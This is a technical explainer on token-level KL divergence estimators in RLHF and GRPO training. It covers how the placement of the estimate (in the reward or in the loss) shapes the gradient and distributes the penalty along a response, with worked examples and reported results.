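# Token-level KL estimators and where the penalty concentrates along a response

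## The KL penalty and its token-by-token estimates

A KL penalty is a term in a language model's training objective that discourages the model from drifting away from an earlier, frozen copy of itself. Developers use it in reinforcement learning, where a model produces answers, receives a score for each one and shifts towards those that score well. The penalty is named after the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Training code cannot compute this divergence exactly for whole responses, so it estimates it from the words the model produced. Programmers can choose from several estimators and put them in either of two places in the code, and these choices together determine which parts of a response the penalty acts on and how strongly. The penalty might be one contributor to shallow safety alignment, in which training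 a model to refuse harmful requests changes it mostly over the first few words of its answer.

### What reinforcement learning changes, and why a penalty holds it back

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt, the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. A sampler draws one token according to those probabilities and appends it to the text, and the model then computes a fresh distribution for the next position. The loop runs until the sampler draws a special end token. The prompt together with the response tokens produced so far is the prefix, and everything the model does at a given position depends on it. The probability of a whole response y = (y_1, …, y_T) to a prompt x is therefore a product, with one factor for each token:

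π_θ(y | x) = π_θ(y_1 | x) · π_θ(y_2 | x, y_1) · … · π_θ(y_T | x, y_1, …, y_{T−1})

Here π_θ is the policy, the usual name for the model in training, and θ stands for its adjustable parameters.

Reinforcement learning needs a reward R(x, y) for each response y to a prompt x. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer. In mathematics or programming, it can come from a program that checks the answer. Training uses a policy gradient because ordinary differentiation doesn't work through random sampling. For each sampled token, the code computes the score, ∇log π_θ(y_t | prefix), which is the direction in parameter space that makes the token more likely. The update moves along the score if the response's reward is above a baseline, and against it if the reward is below.

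A reward model is reliable only on text like its training data, and a policy trained to maximize reward will move away from such text unless something prevents it. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue passages from novels, using a classifier of positive sentiment as the reward. Without a penalty for diverging from the original model, the policy converged on strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!", which the classifier rated 99.97% positive. A bonus for randomness in the output still produced gibberish, because it did not tie the policy to natural language as the penalty does. Ziegler and colleagues also used the penalty to keep the output varied and to keep the policy in the range where the reward model is valid. In their style tasks, it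 was the only part of the training objective that encouraged coherent, on-topic text. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) adds that developers hope the penalty will also limit catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier skills during further training.

The frozen model that anchors the policy is the reference model, π_ref, and is usually the policy as it stood when reinforcement learning began. The objective is

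maximise E_{y∼π_θ}[R(x, y)] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

where E_{y∼π_θ} means the average over responses that the policy itself produces, and the coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. The divergence is

KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) = E_{y∼π_θ}[log π_θ(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)]

The KL divergence is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. It is also asymmetric. The reverse KL, KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref), averages over the policy's responses and becomes large when the policy gives high probability to responses that are improbable under the reference model. The forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), averages over the reference model's responses and becomes large when the policy gives very low probability to responses that the reference model would often produce. Some authors swap these names. The RLHF penalty is meant to be the reverse KL, which is also practical to estimate because training already samples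 responses from the policy.

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, note that the policy that solves this objective multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(R/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 1, the optimal policy makes the higher-reward response about 2.7 times as likely as the other at β = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely at β = 0.1. In both cases, any response with zero probability under the reference model still has zero probability under the optimal policy.

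### From whole responses to single tokens

Because the probability of a response is a product over tokens, its logarithm is a sum, and the divergence between whole responses splits up in the same way. This is the chain rule for KL:

KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) = E_{y∼π_θ}[ Σ_t KL( π_θ(· | x, y_1…y_{t−1}) ‖ π_ref(· | x, y_1…y_{t−1}) ) ]

Each term on the right compares two distributions over the next token, given the same prefix. To prove the equation, we write log π_θ(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) as a sum of per-token differences. We average each difference over the token y_t with its prefix fixed, which gives the per-token KL at that prefix, and then average over prefixes.

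The prefixes come from the policy, so the size of the penalty at a given prefix depends on how often the policy reaches it. Disagreement with the reference model after an opening that the policy never uses adds nothing to the penalty. The formula has no factor that depends on t, so a unit of divergence at the first token adds as much as a unit at the five-hundredth, provided the policy reaches both. If the penalty concentrates in part of a response, the cause is where the two models differ or how the code estimates and differentiates the sum.

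Summing over all possible responses is infeasible because their number grows as the vocabulary size raised to the power of the response length. A single per-token KL can be computed because it sums only over the vocabulary, which has 50,257 entries for GPT-2. Many implementations still avoid this calculation. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023) gives memory as the reason, since the full calculation has to hold two complete distributions at every position of every response. The alternative uses less memory because it stores only two numbers per position, the log-probabilities that the policy and the reference model assigned to the sampled token.

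### Three estimates from one sampled token

Those two numbers combine into a ratio,

r_t = π_ref(y_t | prefix) / π_θ(y_t | prefix)

which is above 1 if the policy has made the sampled token rarer than it was under the reference model, and below 1 if the policy has made it more common. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a post on his personal blog, set out three ways to turn r into an estimate of the reverse KL, and the field still uses his names for them:

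- k1 = −log r
- k2 = ½(log r)²
- k3 = r − 1 − log r

k1 is the quantity inside the definition of KL, so its average over the policy's samples is the KL by construction. The trouble lies with individual samples. KL is never negative, yet k1 is negative whenever the policy has made the sampled token rarer, and so the estimate has to reach a small positive average by cancelling large positive and negative values.

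k3 repairs this by adding r − 1, whose average is zero. Averaging r over the policy's samples means summing π_θ · (π_ref / π_θ) over the vocabulary; the policy's probabilities cancel, and what remains is the sum of the reference model's probabilities, which is 1. Adding a quantity with a known average of zero changes no expected value, and it lowers the variance if the quantity tends to be low when the original estimate is high. Statisticians call such a quantity a control variate. It qualifies here because r − 1 falls as k1 rises. k3 is also never negative. The curve log r is concave and touches the straight line r − 1 at r = 1, so it lies on or below that line everywhere, and k3 is the vertical gap between the two.

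k2 is never negative either, being a square, but nothing makes its average equal to the KL. It works well when the two models are close. Writing u for log r, k3 equals e^u − 1 − u, which expands to u²/2 + u³/6 + …, and k2 is the leading term of that series. Schulman's own argument is more general. The average of k2 belongs to the f-divergences, a family of distance measures that also contains KL, and every smooth member of the family behaves like KL, up to a constant factor, when the distributions nearly coincide. For k2 that factor is 1.

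A two-token vocabulary is enough to check all of this by hand. Suppose at some prefix the policy gives token A a probability of 0.9 and the reference model gives it 0.6.

| | Token A | Token B | Average over the policy's samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| Reference model | 0.6 | 0.4 | |
| r | 0.667 | 4 | 1 |
| k1 | 0.405 | −1.386 | 0.226 |
| k2 | 0.082 | 0.961 | 0.170 |
| k3 | 0.072 | 1.614 | 0.226 |

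The true KL is 0.226. k1 and k3 both average to it, and k2 falls short by a quarter. k1 is positive for the common token A and negative for the rare token B, whereas nearly three quarters of the k3 total comes from B, which the policy draws one time in ten. The two estimators differ most on tokens that the policy has made much rarer. For a token made a hundred times rarer, k1 is −4.6 and k3 is 94.4, compared with 4.6 and 3.6 for one made a hundred times more common.

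### How accurate the estimates are

Schulman tested the three estimates on a case where the true KL is known, two bell curves of equal width with different centres, using ten million samples. The true KL is 0.005 when the centres are 0.1 apart and 0.5 when they are 1 apart. The table gives the bias and the spread (the standard deviation of a single-sample estimate) as multiples of the true KL.

| Estimate | Bias, true KL 0.005 | Spread, true KL 0.005 | Bias, true KL 0.5 | Spread, true KL 0.5 |
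|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| k2 | 0.002 | 1.42 | 0.25 | 1.73 |
| k3 | 0 | 1.42 | 0 | 1.7 |

At the small divergence, bringing the error of an average down to 10% of the true value takes about 40,000 samples with k1 and about 200 with k3. k2 does as well as k3 here, with a bias of 0.2%, but it overestimates the larger divergence by a quarter. Schulman concluded that k3 appeared to be strictly better than k2, which is a fair reading of these numbers.

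k3 does not always have lower variance than k1. For two normal distributions with unit variance and means a distance m apart, the variance of k1 is m² and that of k3 is e^(m²) − 1 − m². k3 has the higher variance once the true KL exceeds about 0.63, only a little above Schulman's second case, and at a true KL of 2 its standard deviation is already three and a half times that of k1. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) make the same point for language models and show that the variance of k3 can be unbounded for some prompts. They trained a GPT-2 model towards positive film reviews and drew 4,000 continuations for each of 512 prompts. k1 gave an average divergence of 6.76 with a spread of 0.16 for single samples, while k3 gave 6.28 with a spread of 2.54. The large spread came from rare samples, often negative reviews, that were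 likely under the original model but very unlikely under the trained one, which makes r enormous. Amini and colleagues attribute k3's lower average to numerical instability in computing r.

That test is harsher than everyday practice. It applied k3 to whole responses, for which r is the product of all the token ratios, while training code applies it token by token and adds up the results. A typical token leaves r near 1, the region where k3 does well. The weakness should then show at the exceptional tokens, the ones the policy has made much rarer and still happens to draw. (Amini and colleagues' own remedy uses the full distribution at each position in place of the sampled token alone.)

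An older way to deal with negative values of k1 is to clamp them to zero. AlpacaFarm, a simulation framework for RLHF research, did this, according to the 2023 study of low-rank adaptation. Clamping lowers the variance but biases the estimate upwards, because the negative values no longer offset the positive ones. In Schulman's first case, clamped values of k1 would average about eight and a half times the true KL.

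k3 also needs conditions that are easy to break. The argument that r averages to 1 requires the policy to give some probability to every token the reference model could produce. A language model sampled as it stands meets this condition, but a sampler that discards unlikely tokens does not. The tokens must also come from the policy whose log-probabilities enter the formula. The documentation of PyTorch's *k3_kl_token_estimate*, a function in a widely used software library, warns that on tokens from any other source the result is still non-negative but no longer estimates a KL in either direction. Training that is off-policy, meaning that the samples come from an older or different version of the policy, runs into exactly this.

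When the policy and the reference model nearly coincide, as they usually do at the start of reinforcement learning, rounding becomes a problem. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (Amos, 2026) shows that k1 then subtracts two almost equal log-probabilities, which the computer may already have rounded to the same number, and that k3 subtracts almost equal quantities a second time. Computing k3 from its series expansion near r = 1 avoids the loss of precision from the second subtraction. How much this matters for training is unclear, because Amos checked the arithmetic without training a model and notes that the reward may contribute more to the gradient than the penalty does at that stage.

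### The right value and the right gradient

The discussion so far, like Schulman's post, concerns the value of a KL estimate. One reason he gave for working from sampled log-probabilities was that in reinforcement learning the KL often serves only as a diagnostic. Training requires the gradient of the penalty, which gives the direction to move θ so that the KL falls. Even when an estimate of the KL is unbiased, its gradient can be a biased estimate of the KL's gradient.

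The reason is that θ enters the KL twice. It appears in the formula under the average, and it also determines which tokens the policy draws. Let f_θ(y) be any estimate computed from a sampled token y. Its average is Σ_y π_θ(y) f_θ(y), and the product rule gives

∇E[f_θ] = E[∇f_θ(y)] + E[f_θ(y) · ∇log π_θ(y)]

Tang and Munos call the first of these terms the path-wise derivative and the other the score-function derivative. The path-wise term measures how the estimate changes with θ when the sampled token is held fixed. The score-function term accounts for the change in what the policy samples. If a token y has a large KL estimate, for example, making y less likely lowers the KL. Automatic differentiation, which computes gradients in training code, treats the sampled tokens as fixed data, so differentiating an estimate directly yields only the path-wise term. *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient*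 (2026) attributes this to the order of differentiation and averaging. The gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients only if the sampling distribution does not depend on θ.

For k1, the omitted term is the entire expected gradient of the KL. The reference model is frozen, so ∇k1 is ∇log π_θ(y), the score. Averaged over the policy's samples, the score is Σ_y π_θ(y) ∇log π_θ(y) = Σ_y ∇π_θ(y) = ∇1 = 0, because probabilities sum to 1 for every θ. Differentiating k1 directly therefore adds zero-mean noise and no penalty. Tang and Munos observed this in a small simulation with 100 possible outputs. They started the policy away from the reference distribution and ran gradient descent using the differentiated k1. The KL rose, probably because the updates amounted to a random walk.

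The two-token example shows how each estimate divides its gradient between the two terms. The gradients below are with respect to the log-odds of token A. A positive gradient moves the policy's probability of A from 0.9 back towards the reference model's 0.6.

| Estimate | Path-wise term | Score-function term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0 | 0.161 | 0.161 |
| k2 | 0.161 | −0.079 | 0.082 |
| k3 | 0.300 | −0.139 | 0.161 |

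The true gradient of the reverse KL is 0.161. For both k1 and k3, the score-function and path-wise terms add up to this gradient, because both estimators have the right average for every θ. Only two of the individual terms in the table are correct on their own, the score-function term of k1 and the path-wise term of k2. The path-wise term of k2 is correct even though the estimator's value is wrong, because differentiating ½(log r)² gives −log r times the score, which is the same as the score-function term of k1. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) lists k1 as having a correct value and a wrong gradient under automatic differentiation, and k2 as having a wrong value and a correct gradient. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) makes the same distinction and adds that the gradient of k2 is biased once the samples are off-policy. The path-wise term of k3, 0.300 here, is the gradient of the forward KL.

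### In the reward or in the loss

Implementations differ in which of the two terms they keep. Shah and colleagues describe the choice as one of placement.

With the penalty in the reward, the code computes the estimate, treats it as a constant and subtracts β times the estimate from the reward. The penalty then affects the parameters only through the policy gradient, which multiplies it by the score. This keeps the score-function term and drops the path-wise one. Ziegler and colleagues used k1 in this way. The path-wise term of k1 is zero on average, so the gradient is correct without it. With k3, dropping the path-wise term causes a serious error. In the two-token example, the remaining score-function term is −0.139, which pushes the policy further from the reference model.

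When the penalty is in the loss, the code adds β times the estimate to the loss and differentiates it with the other terms. This keeps the path-wise term of the gradient and drops the score-function term. GRPO, a popular algorithm for training models to reason, made this placement common, with k3 as the estimate. Shah and colleagues point out that when training is on-policy, meaning each response comes from the current policy, an implementation could in principle keep both terms by adding the estimate to both the reward and the loss.

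Placement also changes how far along a response each token's penalty reaches. For a whole response, the gradient of the reverse KL is

∇KL = E[ Σ_t ∇log π_θ(y_t | prefix) · Σ_{s≥t} k1_s ]

where k1_s is the value of k1 at position s. The inner sum starts at t because a token cannot affect the log-ratios of the tokens before it. Each token's score thus carries the log-ratios of all the tokens that follow as well as its own, and k1 in the reward reproduces this if the algorithm credits each token with the whole of the later penalty. A penalty in the loss has no such reach. It acts at each position on that position's distribution alone, and Tang and Munos show that even k2, correct at every single prefix, then gives only part of the gradient for the whole response.

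Suppose the policy differs from the reference model only at the fiftieth token. A penalty in the loss acts on the distribution at that token. A penalty in the reward does too, but it also multiplies the scores of the forty-nine earlier tokens. Those earlier contributions average to zero if the departure occurs regardless of what came before. If some openings lead to it more often than others, the penalty makes those openings less likely, so part of its effect falls on tokens where the two models agreed.

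## RLHF with PPO: the penalty inside the reward

Early RLHF systems followed Ziegler and colleagues in subtracting k1 from the reward. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI applied the same design to GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. Both groups trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient algorithm that limits how far one batch of samples can move the policy. Many developers have since moved to simpler algorithms, but PPO's handling of the penalty still matters because PPO credits each token with its own divergence and the divergence that follows it.

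### From one penalty per response to one per token

Ziegler and colleagues defined the penalty for the response as a whole. Their policy maximizes the modified reward

R(x, y) − β · log[π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Split over tokens, this penalty is β · Σ_t k1_t. Ouyang and colleagues wrote the same formula but described a penalty at each token. Their reference model was the starting policy, as is usual, which in their case was GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning on answers written by contractors. They used the penalty to limit overoptimization, in which the policy finds answers that the reward model rates too highly. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this sample-based penalty as the usual one.

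The coefficient β can be fixed or adaptive. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KLs, which made them hard to compare. So in some experiments they adjusted β during training, raising it when the measured KL was above a target and lowering it when below. Their rule changed β by at most 2% per update. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) reports that most recent implementations have dropped the adaptive rule. Its own runs used a fixed β of 0.05, or 0.0325 with larger reward models, which are harder to overoptimize. Either way, β multiplies the penalty equally at every position, so it scales the penalty without changing how it is distributed along the response.

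### One update, step by step

A single PPO update runs as follows.

1. The current policy samples a response to each prompt in a batch. In the style tasks of Ziegler and colleagues, a batch held 1,024 responses of 24 tokens each.
2. The reward model gives each finished response a single number, R, and the code computes k1_t for every sampled token.
3. The code gives each token a reward of −β · k1_t. The last token also receives R.
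4. The code adds up the rewards from each token to the end of the response. This sum is the return, G_t = R − β · Σ_{s≥t} k1_s.
5. A second network, the critic (also called the value function), predicts the return from the prefix alone. Subtracting its prediction from G_t gives the advantage, which measures how much better the response turned out than expected at that point.
6. The policy gradient multiplies each token's score, ∇log π_θ(y_t | prefix), by its advantage. PPO can make several passes over the same batch; Ziegler and colleagues made four. After the first pass the policy has changed, so PPO weights each token by its new probability divided by its probability at sampling time. Once that weight has moved outside a narrow band in the direction the advantage favours, the token stops contributing to the update.

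By step 6, the penalty and the reward are combined into one number per token. If the policy has made a token more likely, the token's k1 is positive and lowers its advantage, but a high enough R can outweigh this and make the token even more likely. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* describes a reimplementation of OpenAI's 2019 code that matched the original learning curves very closely on the style tasks.

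### Why each token carries the later penalties

The sum in step 4 is the coefficient that the gradient of the reverse KL requires. To derive it, start from KL = E[Σ_s k1_s]. The path-wise term of k1 averages to zero, which leaves the score-function term:

∇KL = E[ (Σ_s k1_s) · (Σ_t ∇log π_θ(y_t | prefix)) ]

Multiplying out the brackets gives one product for every pair of positions s and t. Take a pair in which s comes before t. By the time the policy draws y_t, the value of k1_s is already settled, and the score of y_t averages to zero over the possible choices. The product therefore averages to zero as well. This argument fails when s comes after t, because y_t is part of the prefix at s and can affect the divergence there. Removing the products that average to zero leaves each token's score multiplied by Σ_{s≥t} k1_s, the whole-response formula from the previous section. For a response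 of 100 tokens, 5,050 of the 10,000 products remain. In their appendix, Tang and Munos split them into two parts:

- own-token part: E[ Σ_t ∇log π_θ(y_t | prefix) · k1_t ]
- later part: E[ Σ_t ∇log π_θ(y_t | prefix) · Σ_{s>t} k1_s ]

The own-token part is the sum of the per-token KL gradients, with the prefixes held fixed. It pulls the distribution at each position towards the reference model's. The later part accounts for how each token changes the prefixes that follow, and therefore the divergence at later positions.

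A loss that sums separate per-token terms gives only the own-token part of the gradient. With k2, the gradient of the term at position s is k1_s times the score of y_s, so k1_s never multiplies the score of an earlier token. Computing each per-token KL exactly over the whole vocabulary would not add the missing terms, because the code would still treat the prefix as fixed. Tang and Munos found that the full gradient reduced the KL faster when they trained a small model to imitate a much larger one.

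The later part can push the policy away from the reference model at a given token. Suppose the policy and the reference model both choose between openings A and B with equal probability. They agree on everything after A, but after B they diverge by 1 nat (the unit of KL when the logarithms are natural), so the expected KL is 0.5 nats. The own-token part is zero at the first token because the models agree there. The later part gives a gradient of 0.25 with respect to the log-odds of B, so the penalty makes B less likely. If training could change only the first token, the KL would reach its minimum of 0.38 nats when the policy chose B with a probability of about 0.27, compared with the reference model's 0.5.

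### A response of 100 tokens

Suppose a policy diverges from the reference model mostly at the start of the answer, with a KL of 2.9 nats at the first token and 0.01 at each of the next 99. The average of k1 at a position is the KL there, so we can find the average coefficients by adding these KL values.

| Token | Own KL only | Sum from the token to the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 3.89 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
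| 50 | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

If each token's coefficient includes only its own KL, the first token has three quarters of the total. If the coefficient instead sums the KL from that token to the end of the response, the first token's share falls to about 7%, because each of the 99 small divergences is also included in the coefficient of every earlier token. The second token has the largest relative increase, and its coefficient becomes 99 times as large.

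These coefficients are a poor guide to how strongly the penalty pulls on each token. Adding the same constant to the coefficient of every possible token at a position doesn't change the average policy gradient, because the score averages to zero. If the remaining 99 tokens contribute an average of 0.99 nats whichever token comes first, they exert no average pull on the first token, but they do add noise. When two distributions are close, the average of k1² is about twice the KL, so k1 at a token with a KL of 0.01 has a standard deviation of about 0.14. The sum over 99 such tokens has a standard deviation of about 1.4. The coefficient at the second token is such a sum, so it is about ten times as noisy as that token's own k1.

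The cancellation applies to the own-token part too. Suppose the policy gives one opening token a probability of 0.999, where the reference model gave it 0.055. The KL at that position is 2.9 nats, but the gradient with respect to the token's log-odds is only about 0.01. In the two-token example used to introduce the estimators, the KL was 0.226 and the gradient was 0.161, so the KL here is almost thirteen times as large while the gradient is about a sixteenth the size. The gradient is small because nearly every sample contains the same token, so there is rarely an alternative to compare its penalty with.

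The later terms influence the choice of a token when that choice changes the divergence that follows. Suppose the 0.99 nats in the 100-token example is an average over two equally common openings, one followed by 0.49 nats and the other by 1.49. The penalty then shifts probability towards the first opening, with a gradient of 0.25 in the log-odds at a β of 1. Such differences are likely at the first words of an answer, which often determine whether the rest is a refusal or an attempt to help. Length alone could create a difference. At 0.01 nats per token, a 20-token refusal accumulates 0.2 nats and a 500-token answer accumulates 5, so the later terms would favour the opening that leads to the refusal. This is inferred from the formula, not measured, and it assumes the same divergence per token in both kinds of answer.

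### What the critic, discounting and GAE change

An exact critic would remove the constants by predicting the expected remaining penalty from the prefix. Subtracting that prediction makes the average coefficient zero at every position, including the first. The expected gradient stays the same because the prediction doesn't depend on which token the policy samples next. Some noise remains because the critic can't predict which tokens will be sampled after the prefix. Tang and Munos remark that useful corrections like this are difficult to compute for individual tokens. PPO trains a network, the critic, to estimate them.

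Ouyang and colleagues initialized their critic from the reward model, which had learned to rate responses without accounting for a KL penalty. This does no harm at first, because the policy and the reference model are identical and the expected penalty is zero. As the policy drifts from the reference model, the critic has to learn the growing penalty from the returns.

Discounting multiplies a reward that arrives k tokens later by γ^k, where γ is at most 1. Ziegler and colleagues set γ to 1, so distant penalties counted in full. With γ = 0.99, the coefficient at token 2 of the example falls from 0.99 to 0.63. Discounting also weakens R, which arrives only at the last token. At that γ, the first token of a 100-token response would receive 37% of R but its own penalty in full. A γ below 1 therefore gives the penalty more weight relative to R at the start of a response.

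Generalized Advantage Estimation (GAE) is another way to compute the advantage, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes as a means of reducing variance. It starts from the critic's error at each step:

δ_t = (reward at t) + γ · V(next prefix) − V(prefix)

Here V is the critic's prediction. The advantage is δ_t + γλ · δ_{t+1} + (γλ)² · δ_{t+2} + …, where λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 this equals the return minus the critic's prediction. At lower values, the advantage depends less on the penalties the policy actually incurs later and more on the critic's forecast of them.

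The effect of GAE on the penalty depends on how good that forecast is. With an exact critic, lowering λ leaves the penalty's average effect unchanged, because δ_t already contains any change in the expected later penalty. It does reduce the noise. At token 2, λ = 0.95 cuts the standard deviation of the coefficient from about 1.4 to 0.45. With a critic that has learned nothing about the penalty, each later k1 shrinks by a factor of 0.95 per token, so a token's coefficient mostly reflects the penalty over about the next 20 tokens. If the second token determined how much the policy would diverge at the eightieth, only 2% of that difference would be included in the second token's coefficient. A real critic presumably lies between these two cases.

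Another variant applies the whole penalty once, at the end of the response, as a literal reading of the 2019 formula suggests. Each token's coefficient then includes the full sum, even the penalties from earlier tokens. Those earlier terms average to zero when multiplied by the score, so without discounting or GAE the average gradient is the same as with a penalty at each token. In the example, the last token's average coefficient is 3.89, rather than the 0.01 it has under the per-token penalty.

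| Set-up | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 50 | Token 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact critic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Discount γ = 0.99, no critic | 3.52 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| GAE, λ = 0.95, critic ignorant of the penalty | 3.09 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| One penalty for the whole response, no critic | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 |

### Restoring the later terms without a critic

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* traces a move towards algorithms that omit the critic, which takes up memory. One of these, GRPO, samples a group of responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Every token in a response receives the result as its advantage. GRPO normally puts the KL penalty in the loss, which drops the part of the gradient that accounts for each token's effect on later penalties.

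*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* proposes a variant called FRPO that puts this part back. It computes the GRPO advantage from the original rewards and then subtracts the sum of the log-ratios from the current token onwards:

A_t = (R − group mean) / (group standard deviation) − β · Σ_{s≥t} k1_s

The log-ratios are already available, so the change takes about ten lines of code and no extra passes through either model. Since the penalty is now part of the advantage, PPO's probability weighting also corrects it when the policy has changed since sampling. GRPO's usual penalty in the loss lacks that correction.

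Subtracting the penalty from the reward before normalization, as PPO practice might suggest, gives every token in a response the same value, which erases the differences between positions. It also makes the penalty's strength depend on the prompt's difficulty. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate. Dividing by it roughly doubles the penalty when half the answers are correct and multiplies it by 4.6 when 5% are. If every answer in the group fails, only the penalties differ. Normalization then scales those differences to unit standard deviation, and β cancels out.

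*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* tested FRPO on three Qwen3 base models, trained on about 12,000 mathematics problems with five responses per prompt and a β of 0.01. All three models collapsed in training when the penalty was added to the reward before normalization. The paper attributes this to the distorted objective, though it reports no run that isolates the cause. The other set-ups trained successfully, and the table gives their unweighted average pass@16 over six mathematics tests. Pass@16 is the percentage of problems for which at least one of 16 sampled answers is correct.

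| Model | Before training | GRPO, no penalty | GRPO, penalty in the loss | FRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.2 | 49.5 | 50.9 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.5 | 59.1 | 68.3 | 66.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 55.6 | 64.6 | 61.8 | 72.6 |

On the largest model, FRPO had the highest pass@16 on all six tests. Its biggest lead over the penalty in the loss was on the AIME 2025 competition, 45.2% against 22.0%. With FRPO, that model also finished with higher entropy (more varied output) and less drift. On the 4B model, the penalty in the loss did better on four of the six tests for pass@16 and on all six for average accuracy. Each AIME test has only 30 problems, and the paper reports no repeated training runs, so FRPO's advantage on the largest model could partly reflect chance. The paper measures accuracy, entropy and overall drift, but doesn't break them down by token position. The results therefore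 support using the later terms as a training signal on one model, but don't show which tokens changed. In the paper's worked examples, FRPO typically produced longer responses than the penalty in the loss did, so any pressure from the accumulated penalty towards short answers did not dominate there.

The derivation in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* also allows a less noisy version. If the code keeps both the path-wise and the score-function terms of k3, the coefficient on a token becomes its own k1 plus the k3 values of all later tokens. For the 99 small divergences in the example, this would cut the standard deviation of the later sum from about 1.4 to 0.14. The paper's k3 experiments left out the path-wise term, so they used k3 for the token itself as well. On the 1.7B model, this version scored 52.4 on average, about the same as k1.

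Another experiment subtracted a baseline from the k3 sum. The baseline was the average KL per token times the number of tokens left in the response. The average score dropped to 47.9. The paper suggests that the baseline was too coarse. Another possible reason is that the number of tokens left depends on what the policy goes on to write, so the baseline differs between token choices and does not cancel. It acts as a small bonus for tokens that lead to longer responses.

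## GRPO: the penalty inside the loss

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced GRPO and moved the penalty from the reward into the loss, explaining that a penalty in the reward would complicate the calculation of the group-based advantage. The paper also replaced k1 with k3, which it described as an unbiased estimate of KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref). With β = 0.04 and 64 responses per question, reinforcement learning raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. Other projects adopted the design, and Tang and Munos point to similar losses in TRL and Open Instruct, two open-source training projects, and in several later papers.

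The penalty's part of the loss is

β · (1/G) Σ_i (1/|y_i|) Σ_t k3_{i,t}

where G is the number of responses in the group and |y_i| is the length of response i in tokens. *DeepSeekMath* made a single update per batch, so its samples came from the current policy and the on-policy formulas apply to it directly.

### How hard the penalty pulls on each token

The reference model is frozen, so the gradient of r_t is −r_t · ∇log π_θ, and the gradient of −log r_t is ∇log π_θ. Adding the two gives

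∇k3_t = (1 − r_t) · ∇log π_θ(y_t | prefix)

The appendix of *DeepSeekMath* gives the same result as a term β(r_t − 1) added to the token's advantage. For k2 in the loss, the coefficient on the score is −log r_t instead. In the table, the penalty makes the sampled token less likely when the coefficient is positive and more likely when it is negative.

| The policy has made the token | r | k2 in the loss | k3 in the loss |
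|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times more common | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 10 times more common | 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| 10% more common | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 10% rarer | 1.11 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| 10 times rarer | 10 | −2.30 | −9 |
| 100 times rarer | 100 | −4.61 | −99 |

The two coefficients nearly agree when r is close to 1. Further out, k2 still treats promotion and suppression alike, but k3's push against a promoted token never exceeds 1, because r can't fall below zero, while its pull towards a suppressed token grows linearly with r, without limit.

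GRPO normalizes the advantages in each group to a standard deviation of 1, so these coefficients can be compared directly with a typical advantage. At β = 0.04, the push against a promoted token is at most 0.04, or 4% of a typical advantage. The pull on a suppressed token becomes as large as a typical advantage once the policy has made the token 26 times less likely than it is under the reference model.

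### Forward KL at each prefix, and no divergence for the whole response

To find the average pull at one prefix, we sum over the vocabulary:

E[(1 − r_t) · ∇log π_θ(y_t | prefix)] = −Σ_y π_ref(y | prefix) · ∇log π_θ(y | prefix) = ∇KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ)

The 1 in the coefficient disappears because the score averages to zero, and π_θ cancels against the denominator of r, leaving the gradient of the forward KL at that prefix. Tang and Munos call this regularization incidental because all of it comes from r − 1, the term Schulman added to reduce variance. Multiplying that term by a constant λ leaves the estimate's average unchanged but multiplies its average gradient by λ. At λ = 0 the estimate is k1, whose average gradient is zero.

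The match with the forward KL doesn't extend to whole responses. The forward KL of a response averages the per-token divergences over prefixes sampled from the reference model, while GRPO averages them over prefixes sampled from the policy. If the policy almost never produces an opening that is common under the reference model, the divergence after that opening gets almost no weight in GRPO but a large weight in the forward KL. Tang and Munos conclude that k3 in the loss does not produce even part of the gradient of any existing whole-sequence divergence.

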